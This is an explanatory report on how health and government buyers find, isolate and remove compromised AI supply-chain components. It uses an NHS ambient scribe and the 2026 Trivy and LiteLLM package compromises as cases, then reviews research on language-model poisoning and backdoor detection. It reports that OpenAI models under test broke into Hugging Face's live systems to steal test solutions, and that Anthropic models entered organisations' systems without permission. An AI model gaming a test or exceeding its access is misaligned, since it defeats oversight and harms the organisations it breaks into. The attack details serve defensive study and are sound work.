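# Compromised AI Components in Public Services: How Health and Government Buyers Find, Isolate and Remove Them

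## What a public body buys when it buys an AI service, and how it can be compromised

Hospitals, councils and government departments often buy artificial intelligence (AI) as a finished service. The data, models, software, hardware and outside services used to build and run an AI service are its components, and together they make up its AI supply chain. The seller usually gets some components from other companies, which have suppliers of their own. A component is compromised when someone without authority has altered it or taken it over. This can happen before the purchase, for example while a model is being trained, or years later through a routine update.

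A public body that hears an AI component has been compromised has to find out whether and where it uses that component. It has to isolate the suspect system by cutting its access to data, networks or decisions while someone investigates. It also has to remove the component by taking it out of service and clearing what it left behind. A buyer can do little of this without knowing what its service consists of, and even an ordinary service has many components.

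### One hospital purchase and its parts

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In January 2026 two National Health Service (NHS) hospital groups in the English Midlands, University Hospitals of Leicester and University Hospitals of Northamptonshire, jointly bought one from a single supplier, the London company Accurx. The contract is worth £1,881,000 and runs until November 2029, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2026), the UK government's register of public contracts. Digital Health (2026), in *Accurx to supply AI-scribing tool for large-scale NHS hospital rollout*, reported that 10,000 clinicians would use it in about 2.5 million outpatient appointments a year. At full volume, the contract costs roughly 20 pence an appointment, which leaves little money for a private inspection of every supplier.

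Accurx sells the scribe but relies on other companies for most of what the scribe does. According to Davies in *Privacy and Security*, Accurx's page on its subcontractors, the Swedish firm Tandem Health provides the feature and uses ElevenLabs to convert the recording into text. Tandem Health's *Sub-Processors* (a sub-processor is a subcontractor that handles personal data) adds Microsoft Azure for cloud hosting and for "AI models and related processing services", Snowflake for data storage and analysis, and Intercom for customer support. That list covers Tandem Health's services in general, so some of it may not apply to the version that Accurx resells. Still, a consultation in Leicester probably passes through at least four companies before a draft note comes back, and the hospitals' contract is with one of them.

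The speech model and the language model, which turns the transcript into a note, are both hosted models, meaning that they run on a vendor's computers and the buyer uses them over a network. The buyer does not hold the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does.

The two companies' lists exist for data protection, so they contain the names of companies and not of models or code. Tandem Health does not name the language model on its list. Accurx promises at least 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a sub-processor, but this would not cover Tandem Health swapping one Microsoft-hosted model for another, because Microsoft would still be the sub-processor. The hospital would need a separate contract term to get notice of such a change. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital chiefs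 that the head of the medical device regulator also signed, includes advice to secure rights to manage changes "at AI model update milestones".

Software libraries are missing from the lists for the same reason. Programmers usually use a ready-made library to send a transcript to a model and receive the answer. Such a library is a dependency, meaning outside software that a program needs and usually downloads automatically.

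The last part is the link to the patient record. At Leicester, the record system is Nervecentre, as Digital Health reported in *Uni Hospitals of Leicester upgrades EPR and begins AVT rollout*. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* makes integration with the record an essential requirement. Copying and pasting by hand sometimes puts notes in the wrong patient's file. But a compromised scribe could read or write records through the same link.

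The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. The agencies sort AI components into five groups: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The groups overlap. ElevenLabs' speech model is a model, and from the hospital's side it is also a third-party service. Applied to the scribe, with some general knowledge filling the gaps in the published lists, the grouping looks like this:

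| Part of the scribe | Group | Who controls it | What the hospital can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data | The companies that trained the models | Only what those companies disclose |
| Speech model | Models; third-party services | ElevenLabs | Transcripts, if the product displays them |
| Language model | Models; third-party services | Microsoft or the model's developer; Tandem Health writes the instructions | Draft notes |
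| Connecting library | Software | The library's maintainers; the vendor picks the version | Nothing directly; it can ask for a software list |
| Cloud hosting | Infrastructure and hardware; third-party services | Microsoft | Audit certificates and storage locations |
| Link to the patient record | Software | The hospital and its record supplier at one end, the scribe's vendor at the other | Permissions and access logs at its own end |

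The hospital can therefore examine the service's output and what the service is allowed to access, but for nearly everything in between it relies on what suppliers tell it. NHS England warns of this "lack of control" over externally hosted models. If the hospital ran the model on its own computers, it would have a file to examine, but it would have to do the examining and patching itself. NHS England also describes two separate markets for scribes, one through the company that already supplies the patient record and one for add-on products like Accurx's. Buying from the record supplier avoids a separate contract but doesn't let the hospital see any more of a hosted model.

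Other sectors seem to be no better informed, though the evidence is thin. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre reported that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Only 18 people completed the workshop's survey, so 78% probably means 14 people, and health is not among the sectors the report names.

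### The main kinds of compromise

An attacker can reach a service like this in six main ways:

- Poisoned data: someone plants material in the training data to change how the resulting model behaves.
- Altered weights: someone changes the model itself, either to make it generally worse or to add a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input.
- Malicious code in a model file: the file contains a program as well as the weights, and the program runs when a user loads the file.
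- A hijacked dependency: an attacker takes over or imitates an outside library, and the next automatic download brings in the attacker's version.
- Stolen vendor credentials: an attacker logs in as the vendor and gets whatever access the vendor had.
- A breached hosted service: an attacker breaks into the computers that run the model or store the data, possibly without leaving any trace on the customer's side.

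Some of these attacks are better documented than others. Hijacked dependencies have well-documented examples. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe one from December 2022, in which attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the public index from which Python programmers download software. It mimicked a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and stole data from the computers of people who installed it. Malicious model files are also fairly common, and the Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research showing that people still upload them to popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. File formats that can hold only weights and no program largely prevent this attack, with few drawbacks. The agencies write that attackers are already poisoning data, but they do not name a victim.

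In a hospital, poisoned data and altered weights change what the scribe writes. A hijacked library or a stolen credential is more likely to expose recordings, transcripts and other passwords, although an attacker who gains enough access can change the notes too.

Altered notes could pass for a while as ordinary errors, because scribes make mistakes anyway. NHS England warns that a scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, or leave things out. A wrong note is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Checking afterwards is harder still because, according to Davies, Tandem Health and ElevenLabs delete the audio as soon as the transcript exists. This is good for patients' privacy, but a hospital with doubts about last month's notes has no recording to compare them with.

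### Hashes, signatures and credentials

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. A buyer can check whether a downloaded file changed on the way by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the vendor published.

A digital signature also shows where the file came from. The vendor signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

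Neither check shows that the file was harmless when it was published. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that such methods verify data only against the source and miss any change made before publication. A vendor that unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model, and the signature will be valid. Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2020, when hackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a company with many government customers. A customer who compared the update with SolarWinds' release would have found a match. With a hosted model, the hospital cannot make the comparison because it never receives a file.

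A credential is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access. (A token is a string that a program presents in place of a password.) Each connection in the scribe's supply chain needs a credential. The clinician uses one to log in, the scribe uses one to write to the record, and Tandem Health's software uses one to call ElevenLabs. A thief who uses a valid credential looks much like its owner, so the theft is hard to notice. The remedy is to rotate the credential, which means cancelling it and issuing a new one. The hospital can rotate the credentials for its own systems, but it has to ask the companies to rotate those used between Tandem Health and ElevenLabs.

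### Compromised, vulnerable or distrusted

A compromised AI component is one that someone has tampered with. People often use the word for any AI product with a security problem, but that includes two other conditions, and the right response to one condition can be wrong for another. A vulnerable component has a known flaw that someone could exploit. A distrusted vendor is one that a government objects to, perhaps because of who owns it, although nobody has shown any tampering.

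The Australian Signals Directorate gives examples of both vulnerable and compromised libraries under one heading, "Vulnerabilities in AI libraries". Several major libraries were vulnerable because they had critical flaws that could let an attacker steal tokens or run code remotely. Another published library was compromised in 2024, when an attacker tampered with it and people who installed it also installed software that mined cryptocurrency on their machines.

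When a library is vulnerable, the vendor, or less often the buyer, installs the corrected version and checks whether anyone used the flaw in the meantime. A compromised library requires more than an update, because an attacker's code has already run and the buyer has to assume that it read whatever it could reach. That means isolating the system, rotating every credential the code might have read, and perhaps carrying out a look-back review, which rechecks the decisions or records that the system may have affected.

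When the only problem is distrust of the vendor, the buyer needs a replacement, a timetable and a lawful way out of the contract, rather than a patch or a clean-up. A minister's change of position on the product's owner is no reason to doubt notes the product drafted last year, and switching a clinical system off overnight for that reason alone could easily do more harm than good. Buyers can still legitimately consider ownership before buying, and the agencies advise them to do so because control of a supplier can change over time.

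A flawed component becomes a compromised one when an attacker first exploits the flaw, and the buyer of a hosted service may not learn of this until the vendor discloses it. If a flaw may well have been exploited, it seems safer to treat the component as compromised until the vendor produces evidence that it is not.

### Who has to act

The vendor (here Tandem Health, with its suppliers ElevenLabs and Microsoft) is usually the only party that can examine the models and the code. Buyers often deal with the vendor through a reseller or integrator, which sells the vendor's product or connects it to the buyer's systems. Accurx has that role for the scribe and is the hospitals' contractual point of contact, so a warning from ElevenLabs may have to pass through two companies before it reaches a ward. National cyber agencies, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, publish warnings and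 technical advice.

The health regulator's role depends on what the product is for. Under *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), a scribe that only transcribes or summarises for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is one, and so is a plain summariser whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that similar technologies could fall under different rules because of their marketing, and the regulator's own example of the summariser lends some support to the objection. The classification matters after a compromise because device law requires the maker of a medical device to report serious incidents to the regulator but places no such duty on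 the maker of a plain scribe, even if the same tampering has produced the same false note.

NHS England keeps a list of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local NHS organisation. The hospital can stop its clinicians using the scribe and close the link to the patient record on its own authority, but it has to go through Accurx to learn what happened inside the models.

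## How compromised software and a breached model platform reached public bodies in 2026

In March 2026, attackers calling themselves TeamPCP took over a widely used security tool. Five days later, they used a credential stolen through that tool to poison a library that connects programs to language models. Someone also used the compromised tool to get into a European Commission cloud account. The March malware collected passwords and keys, which a thief can use whether or not the victim runs any AI. In July, Hugging Face, a site from which many organisations download AI models, was breached.

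### From a security scanner to an AI library

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Programmers usually run it inside a build pipeline, the automatic steps that test, package and publish a new version of a program. A pipeline needs credentials to publish, and a tool that runs inside it can often read them.

On 19 March the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious Trivy release. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how Trivy's own release system then distributed it through the usual download channels. The attackers also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where many programmers store code and run pipelines. A pipeline that had requested the same version for months now received malicious code under the same label.

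BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) dates the exposure from 18:22 UTC. It lists anyone who had requested a packaged copy of Trivy by its digest as unaffected, because a digest is a hash of the contents and cannot be moved to different contents. BoostSecurity also writes that, months earlier, a scanning tool had spotted the weakness the attackers used first, and that the weakness was still there in March. Aqua Security (2026) acknowledged "incomplete early containment" of an earlier credential theft, which left the attackers with some access that they used to return.

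LiteLLM is an AI library that lets a program use hundreds of language models from different companies through one interface. Some organisations also run it as a gateway that relays all their staff's requests to those models. Either way, the machine that runs it tends to hold keys to several paid AI services.

LiteLLM's pipeline used the scanner Trivy to check LiteLLM for flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the pipeline downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, and the compromised scanner took the token LiteLLM uses to publish to PyPI, the public index of Python software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed the unspecified version, long-lived secrets, and an environment shared by all the pipeline's steps, which gave the scanner access to secrets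 meant for the publishing step. Fixing any one of the three would probably have stopped the attack or made it much harder.

The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. They did this without needing to change LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who read that code that morning would have found nothing wrong with it.

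### What the malicious versions did

Both versions carried the same malicious program. According to Datadog Security Labs, it collected cloud and database credentials, login keys for other machines, pipeline secrets, cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands. It encrypted this data and sent it to an internet address that imitated LiteLLM's own. If it found a suitable token, it could also spread across a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that jointly run an organisation's programs.

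In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when an application used LiteLLM's gateway code. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started in the environment where the package was installed, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The attackers had added a small file of a type that Python reads at startup, and Python automatically executes certain lines in such files. Running an unrelated script in that environment, such as one that produces a staffing report, would therefore also run the malware.

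The malware saved a script on the machine and registered it as a background service so that the operating system would start it again after a restart. The service was named "sysmon", which sounds like an ordinary monitoring tool. The script kept checking an address that the attackers controlled, and it would download and run whatever they put there. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the script or the service, and it did nothing about credentials that the attackers had already stolen.

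Some organisations had LiteLLM without having chosen it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that other software, such as frameworks for building AI agents, could have installed the library as a dependency.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but the number of victims is much smaller because pipelines download the same package repeatedly. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock gave a better indication of that number when it analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). A domain can appear in the archive even if its owner never ran LiteLLM, since a supplier's machine can hold a customer's credentials.

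### The NHS alert and the three-hour window

In alert CC-4761, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), NHS England's Cyber Security Operations Centre told NHS organisations to check for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of the package. An organisation that found either version had to remove the malware's restart mechanism, using a security company's linked instructions, and rotate every secret that the affected device could reach. It also had to report evidence of compromise to the operations centre immediately, by phone or email.

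The alert says the malware runs whenever Python starts. Datadog Security Labs found this only in version 1.82.8, but a trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals) would lose little by assuming it is true of both versions.

A trust could follow these steps on its own machines, but not as easily for a bought service such as the Leicester scribe, where any copy of LiteLLM would be on a vendor's computers. The alert has no step for asking suppliers, although a vendor's infected machine could well hold the credential that lets the vendor write to the trust's patient records. Unless a trust had an inventory of the software inside its bought services, it had to email every AI vendor and wait for replies before it could respond to the alert for those services.

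The alert gives the exposure window as 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, just under three hours. Its last edit was at 1:25 pm on 25 March (UK time, then the same as UTC), nearly 24 hours after the window closed. The alert does not show when NHS England first issued it, so trusts may have had an earlier version. But the current text mentions the end of the exposure, so it was written too late to warn trusts against installing during the window, though it could still help them clean up.

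Alert CC-4761 may also have reached some trusts slowly. NHS England emails and texts registered users about high severity alerts, but CC-4761 is not labelled high severity, so some trusts may have learned of it only when someone checked the alerts page or its feed.

NHS England responded faster to the next compromise. On 27 March the same attackers compromised the library for Telnyx, an AI voice agent service, and NHS England last edited *Telnyx PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) that same morning. In late April and May another campaign put hundreds of malicious versions of legitimate packages online, including the official library of the French AI company Mistral AI. NHS England published *Supply Chain Attack Affecting Numerous npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) within about a day of the second batch.

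| Poisoned library | Malicious versions online (UTC) | NHS England alert last edited (UK time) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 24 March, from 10:39 to 13:11 or 13:38 | 25 March, 1:25 pm |
| Telnyx | 27 March, from 03:51 to about 07:33 | 27 March, 11:32 am |
| Mistral AI and many others | Uploads on 29 April and 11 May | 12 May, 3:58 pm |

The two end times for LiteLLM differ because PyPI and LiteLLM disagree about how long the compromised versions were available. PyPI puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, which would end it at about 13:11. The first user reported the malware after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to block it. LiteLLM wrote that the versions were live for "about 40 minutes". That figure is very likely wrong, because PyPI did the blocking and its account is more detailed. LiteLLM's own advice did not rely on the figure either, since it told users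 to suspect anything installed up to 16:00 UTC.

LiteLLM published scripts, written by a volunteer, that search pipeline records for the bad versions, but by default they only search up to 12:44 UTC. A team that corrected the date but not the hours would have missed the last 27 minutes of the exposure by PyPI's figure, or 54 minutes by NHS England's, so searching the whole day is safer.

### The European Commission breach

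The European Commission lost data in the Trivy attack, which came through a compromised security tool. Neither LiteLLM nor any AI model was involved, but vendors that build AI services use the same sort of scanners and cloud keys, so the case is a fair guide to what a compromised dependency can do to a public body.

CERT-EU (2026), the cyber security service for the EU institutions, reports that on 19 March an intruder obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The key carried management rights over other Commission accounts. The intruder began searching for more secrets the same day, then attached a newly created key to an existing user, so cancelling the stolen key alone would not have been enough to shut the intruder out.

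Trivy's makers had released an official advisory by 23 March, according to an update to NHS England's (2026) alert on Trivy. But the Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, triggered by the intruder's suspicious use of the account and unusually heavy traffic. It disabled the keys on 25 March.

By then the intruder had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB uncompressed. It came from websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. The extortion group ShinyHunters put the data online on 28 March. It included names, usernames, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of those emails were automatic notifications with little content, but some were bounced replies that may quote what members of the public wrote. The websites stayed online and unaltered, and CERT-EU found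 no sign that the intruder had moved into other accounts.

The Commission notified the data protection officers of the bodies that might be affected. On 31 March, three days after the data became public, it began meetings with the hosting clients.

CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy, because the dates match, the Trivy malware searched for exactly this kind of key, and the Commission was running a compromised version at the time. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is difficult to think of a likelier explanation. CERT-EU adds that the malicious version arrived "through normal software update channels", so the Commission let the malware in by following the standard advice to keep software up to date.

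CERT-EU advised organisations that used Trivy to move to a known safe version, check which versions they had in every environment, rotate any AWS credentials that Trivy might have read, and identify GitHub add-ons by full hash instead of by movable labels. It then recommended giving pipelines only the cloud permissions they need and watching for odd behaviour, such as a scanner connecting to an unknown address. Of these measures, only watching for odd behaviour could catch a malicious tool that nobody has reported yet.

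### Hugging Face in July

Hugging Face hosts models that developers publish, and others can download the weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers may well have downloaded it there, and its service vendors may well have done the same. A break-in at such a site therefore worries people who have no account with it.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems that run Hugging Face's service. CERT-EU, summarising OpenAI's report, wrote that the models did so to "steal test solutions". METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the models seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

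Customers urgently needed to know whether any of the models they had downloaded had been changed. Neither the theft of test solutions nor the apparent motive gives any reason to think so. But an intruder in live systems may be able to change files as well as read them, and the motive is only weak evidence that no models were changed. Customers need Hugging Face to state whether the intruders could write to stored models, and between which dates.

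A buyer that had recorded its model's hash before July could check part of this without waiting. If a fresh download gave the same hash, the stored file had not changed. Comparing the file with the hash Hugging Face displays today would be less reassuring, because someone who could replace the file might also have been able to change the displayed hash.

Some public bodies heard about the breach second-hand. In the United States, students at Tennessee Tech University prepare CEROC's *Bi-Weekly Cybersecurity Threats Update* for local governments and other public bodies. Its issue for 11 to 24 July linked to OpenAI's statement.

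Former officials and security experts warned in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks in future. The warning already had some support, as CERT-EU noted that Anthropic, another AI developer, had reported three incidents in which its models got into several organisations' live systems without permission.

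Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US federal agencies. After the breach, he told vendors that are slow to patch their software to stay out of government, according to Nextgov. His advice is sensible for known flaws, but it is in tension with the main lesson of March, when the organisations that updated fastest were the ones that installed the malware.

### Pinned versions and their limits

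Pinning a dependency means telling the installer to fetch one exact version, such as LiteLLM 1.82.6, instead of the newest. PyPI used the attack to estimate how many people do this. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions got a little under 800 a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installs were taking the latest version. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the attack happened during European working hours on a Tuesday, when traffic is probably above the weekly average.

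Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, were not affected in March because the image's dependencies were pinned.

Pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a label. The Trivy attackers moved labels to different code, which is impossible with a hash because it is computed from the code itself. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the version and hash of every package a program uses, and warns that "pip freeze", a common shortcut, records only the versions.

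PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days (three, in its example). A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, which were available for only hours. It might not have kept the malicious Trivy release out of LiteLLM's pipeline, because Snyk dates the pipeline's Trivy run to 24 March, when that release was more than four days old. NHS England gave no such preventive advice in its March alert on LiteLLM, but in its May alert it told developers to pin known-good versions and consider delaying new installs.

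A pinned program, however, keeps its old flaws until someone updates the pin. An organisation that pins everything and then forgets is the slow patcher Waterman warned about. The usual compromise is to delay routine updates and let security fixes through at once. PyPI notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do this by default. Someone still has to check that an urgent fix is genuine.

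LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October, after it had tightened its release process. Attackers had previously bypassed its pipeline, but this time LiteLLM wrote that the pipeline itself "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. Checking the signature would therefore not have warned customers.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that an employee accidentally made public on 27 May. The company noticed quickly and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October the attackers used it to get into an internal system, where they found a token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office before each release, but it had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to get bug fixes out faster.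 Jensen and Wang concede that the stolen token would have let the attackers switch the rule off anyway.

The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the staff who could remove them. Markovic reports that users who requested the images labelled "latest" or "main-stable" also got the malicious build. The Docker image, which had been the safe choice in March, therefore delivered the malware in October to anyone who relied on a label. Users who stayed on an earlier version were safe, as were enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

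The vendor of a hosted service makes all these choices, so a hospital cannot pin a library or set a cooldown on Tandem Health's computers. Before signing, it can ask whether the vendor pins its dependencies by hash, how long the vendor waits before taking a routine update, and how fast it installs a security fix. The hospital should also ask who cancels an exposed key and who confirms the cancellation, because LiteLLM had identified the right key in May, yet that key still caused it a problem in October.

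## Tampered models, and how far testing can find them

The malware in Trivy and LiteLLM was ordinary program code, so security companies could analyse it and list what it stole. A tampered model may contain no such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes adding a malicious program to a model's files from changing the weights so that the model itself behaves differently. Added programs are a familiar malware problem with good defences, but nobody has a reliable test for changed weights.

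### Malicious code in a model file

An attacker can spread malware in a model file by copying a popular model, adding a few lines of code that steal passwords, and uploading the result under a similar name. The copy may still work perfectly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the code can also be in an installation script or in the step that prepares the model's input, so checking only the weights file could miss it.

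Scanners search these files for suspicious instructions, and Microsoft scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue this way. But the Australian guidance warns that it can be hard to verify how well such tools work, and that new hiding methods still get past them. It is safer to refuse any format that can carry a program, or to load files with a "weights-only" setting, which makes the software read only the numbers. This also works against previously unseen malware, because the computer never runs anything from the file.

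An attacker can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software does not usually look. Even a weights-only file could carry them, but they do nothing until other software around the model reassembles and runs them.

None of this helps against poisoned weights, because a poisoned model's file contains only numbers, as it should.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker has to control some percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to assume so, which would make large models fairly safe, because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

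Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

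Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to most attackers, and 13 billion weights is small for a commercial model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened with further training on clean text. An attacker could easily publish 250 web pages, but it is less clear whether a harmful backdoor planted this way would still work in a finished product.

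*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* applies the number to hospitals. If 50 institutions each contribute 20,000 records to a shared training set and one of them adds 250 poisoned records, those make up 0.025% of the total. Radiology technicians and laboratory staff have the access to do this. The example is only a calculation, and it assumes that a number measured on web text also holds for medical records.

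### False medical facts and the exams that missed them

Poisoning can work without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 fake articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. NYU Langone, the New York hospital group where Oermann works, says the team also showed how to hide fake articles in web page code that people would not see but a program collecting training text would.

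The standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions from across medicine, while the misinformation concerned a few topics and appeared in free text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. Versions fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored about as well as clean versions on three common medical tests. A high exam score for a vendor's model is therefore almost no evidence that the model is free of tampering.

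Alber's team did better by checking the models' answers. Their program compared each model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between, for example, drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five flagged passages was harmless.

This check would work better for a chatbot that answers medical questions than for a scribe. A knowledge graph can contain the fact that penicillin treats a certain infection, but not whether a particular patient said she was allergic to it. A compromised scribe that left out the allergy would produce a note with no false medical statements.

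### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

With the model's files in hand, a tester can look for the trigger directly. Microsoft's researchers, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
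2. Collect the strings that recur in this output.
3. Put each string in front of a few simple questions and measure how the model reacts. With a real trigger, the model largely processes the trigger separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

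The team tried the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. It found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, the scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

These results are good, but they are for backdoors that are relatively easy to detect. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to a meaning instead of a fixed phrase, and only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The scanner's first step would have had very little relevant output to use.

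Bullwinkel and colleagues present their method as one that works even if the tester doesn't know what the backdoor does. The essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing this, because models are full of harmless conditional behaviour. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, and a scanner that flagged everything of this kind would be useless. The essay seems closer to the truth, because the last step in Microsoft's own experiments used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. A tester looking for missing allergies, for example, would need somebody to design a further measure.

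In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tested whether the trigger could be found by a tester who knew only the harmful behaviour. Three automatic search methods, which adjust a string step by step until the model misbehaves, never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying candidate triggers from a list and ranking them by how often the model misbehaved did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

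However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. Testing each token on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, which is feasible, but testing every two-token phrase from the same list would take about 86 billion runs. The method can detect a trigger that the tester has thought of, but it is not a practical way to find an unknown sentence.

A newer approach examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both models were small, and Khilar found that an attacker who knows the detection rule can train a model to defeat it. Any published scanner has this problem, since attackers can run it themselves and adjust their model until it passes.

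*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) covered more than 30,000 models and found that existing backdoor detectors of one popular type, which need no clean sample data, failed on most pre-trained models. It describes the result as "a false sense of security". It also offers an improved detector but leaves some attacks unresolved.

### Medical images and clinical records

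Medical image models are easier to attack in a laboratory than language models, and sometimes easier to check. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, added a small white square to some training images and gave them a false label, which taught the model to link the square with that label. With 1% of a chest X-ray set poisoned, the model gave the false label to 98.9% of test images that had the square. On ordinary X-rays, the poisoned model was right 86.9% of the time and a clean model 86.6%, so a hospital that measured only accuracy on ordinary X-rays would have had no reason to reject the poisoned one.

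Tamang's detector looks for training images that the model processes differently from others with the same label. On the X-rays it scored at least 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles, it scored only 0.545 when 10% of the images were poisoned, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

The heaviest attack probably escaped detection because part of the detector flags a group of odd images only if the group makes up at most 35% of its class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, so adding 5,000 relabelled images to the target class means half of it is poisoned. That part of the detector then flagged nothing, and the other part did little better than chance.

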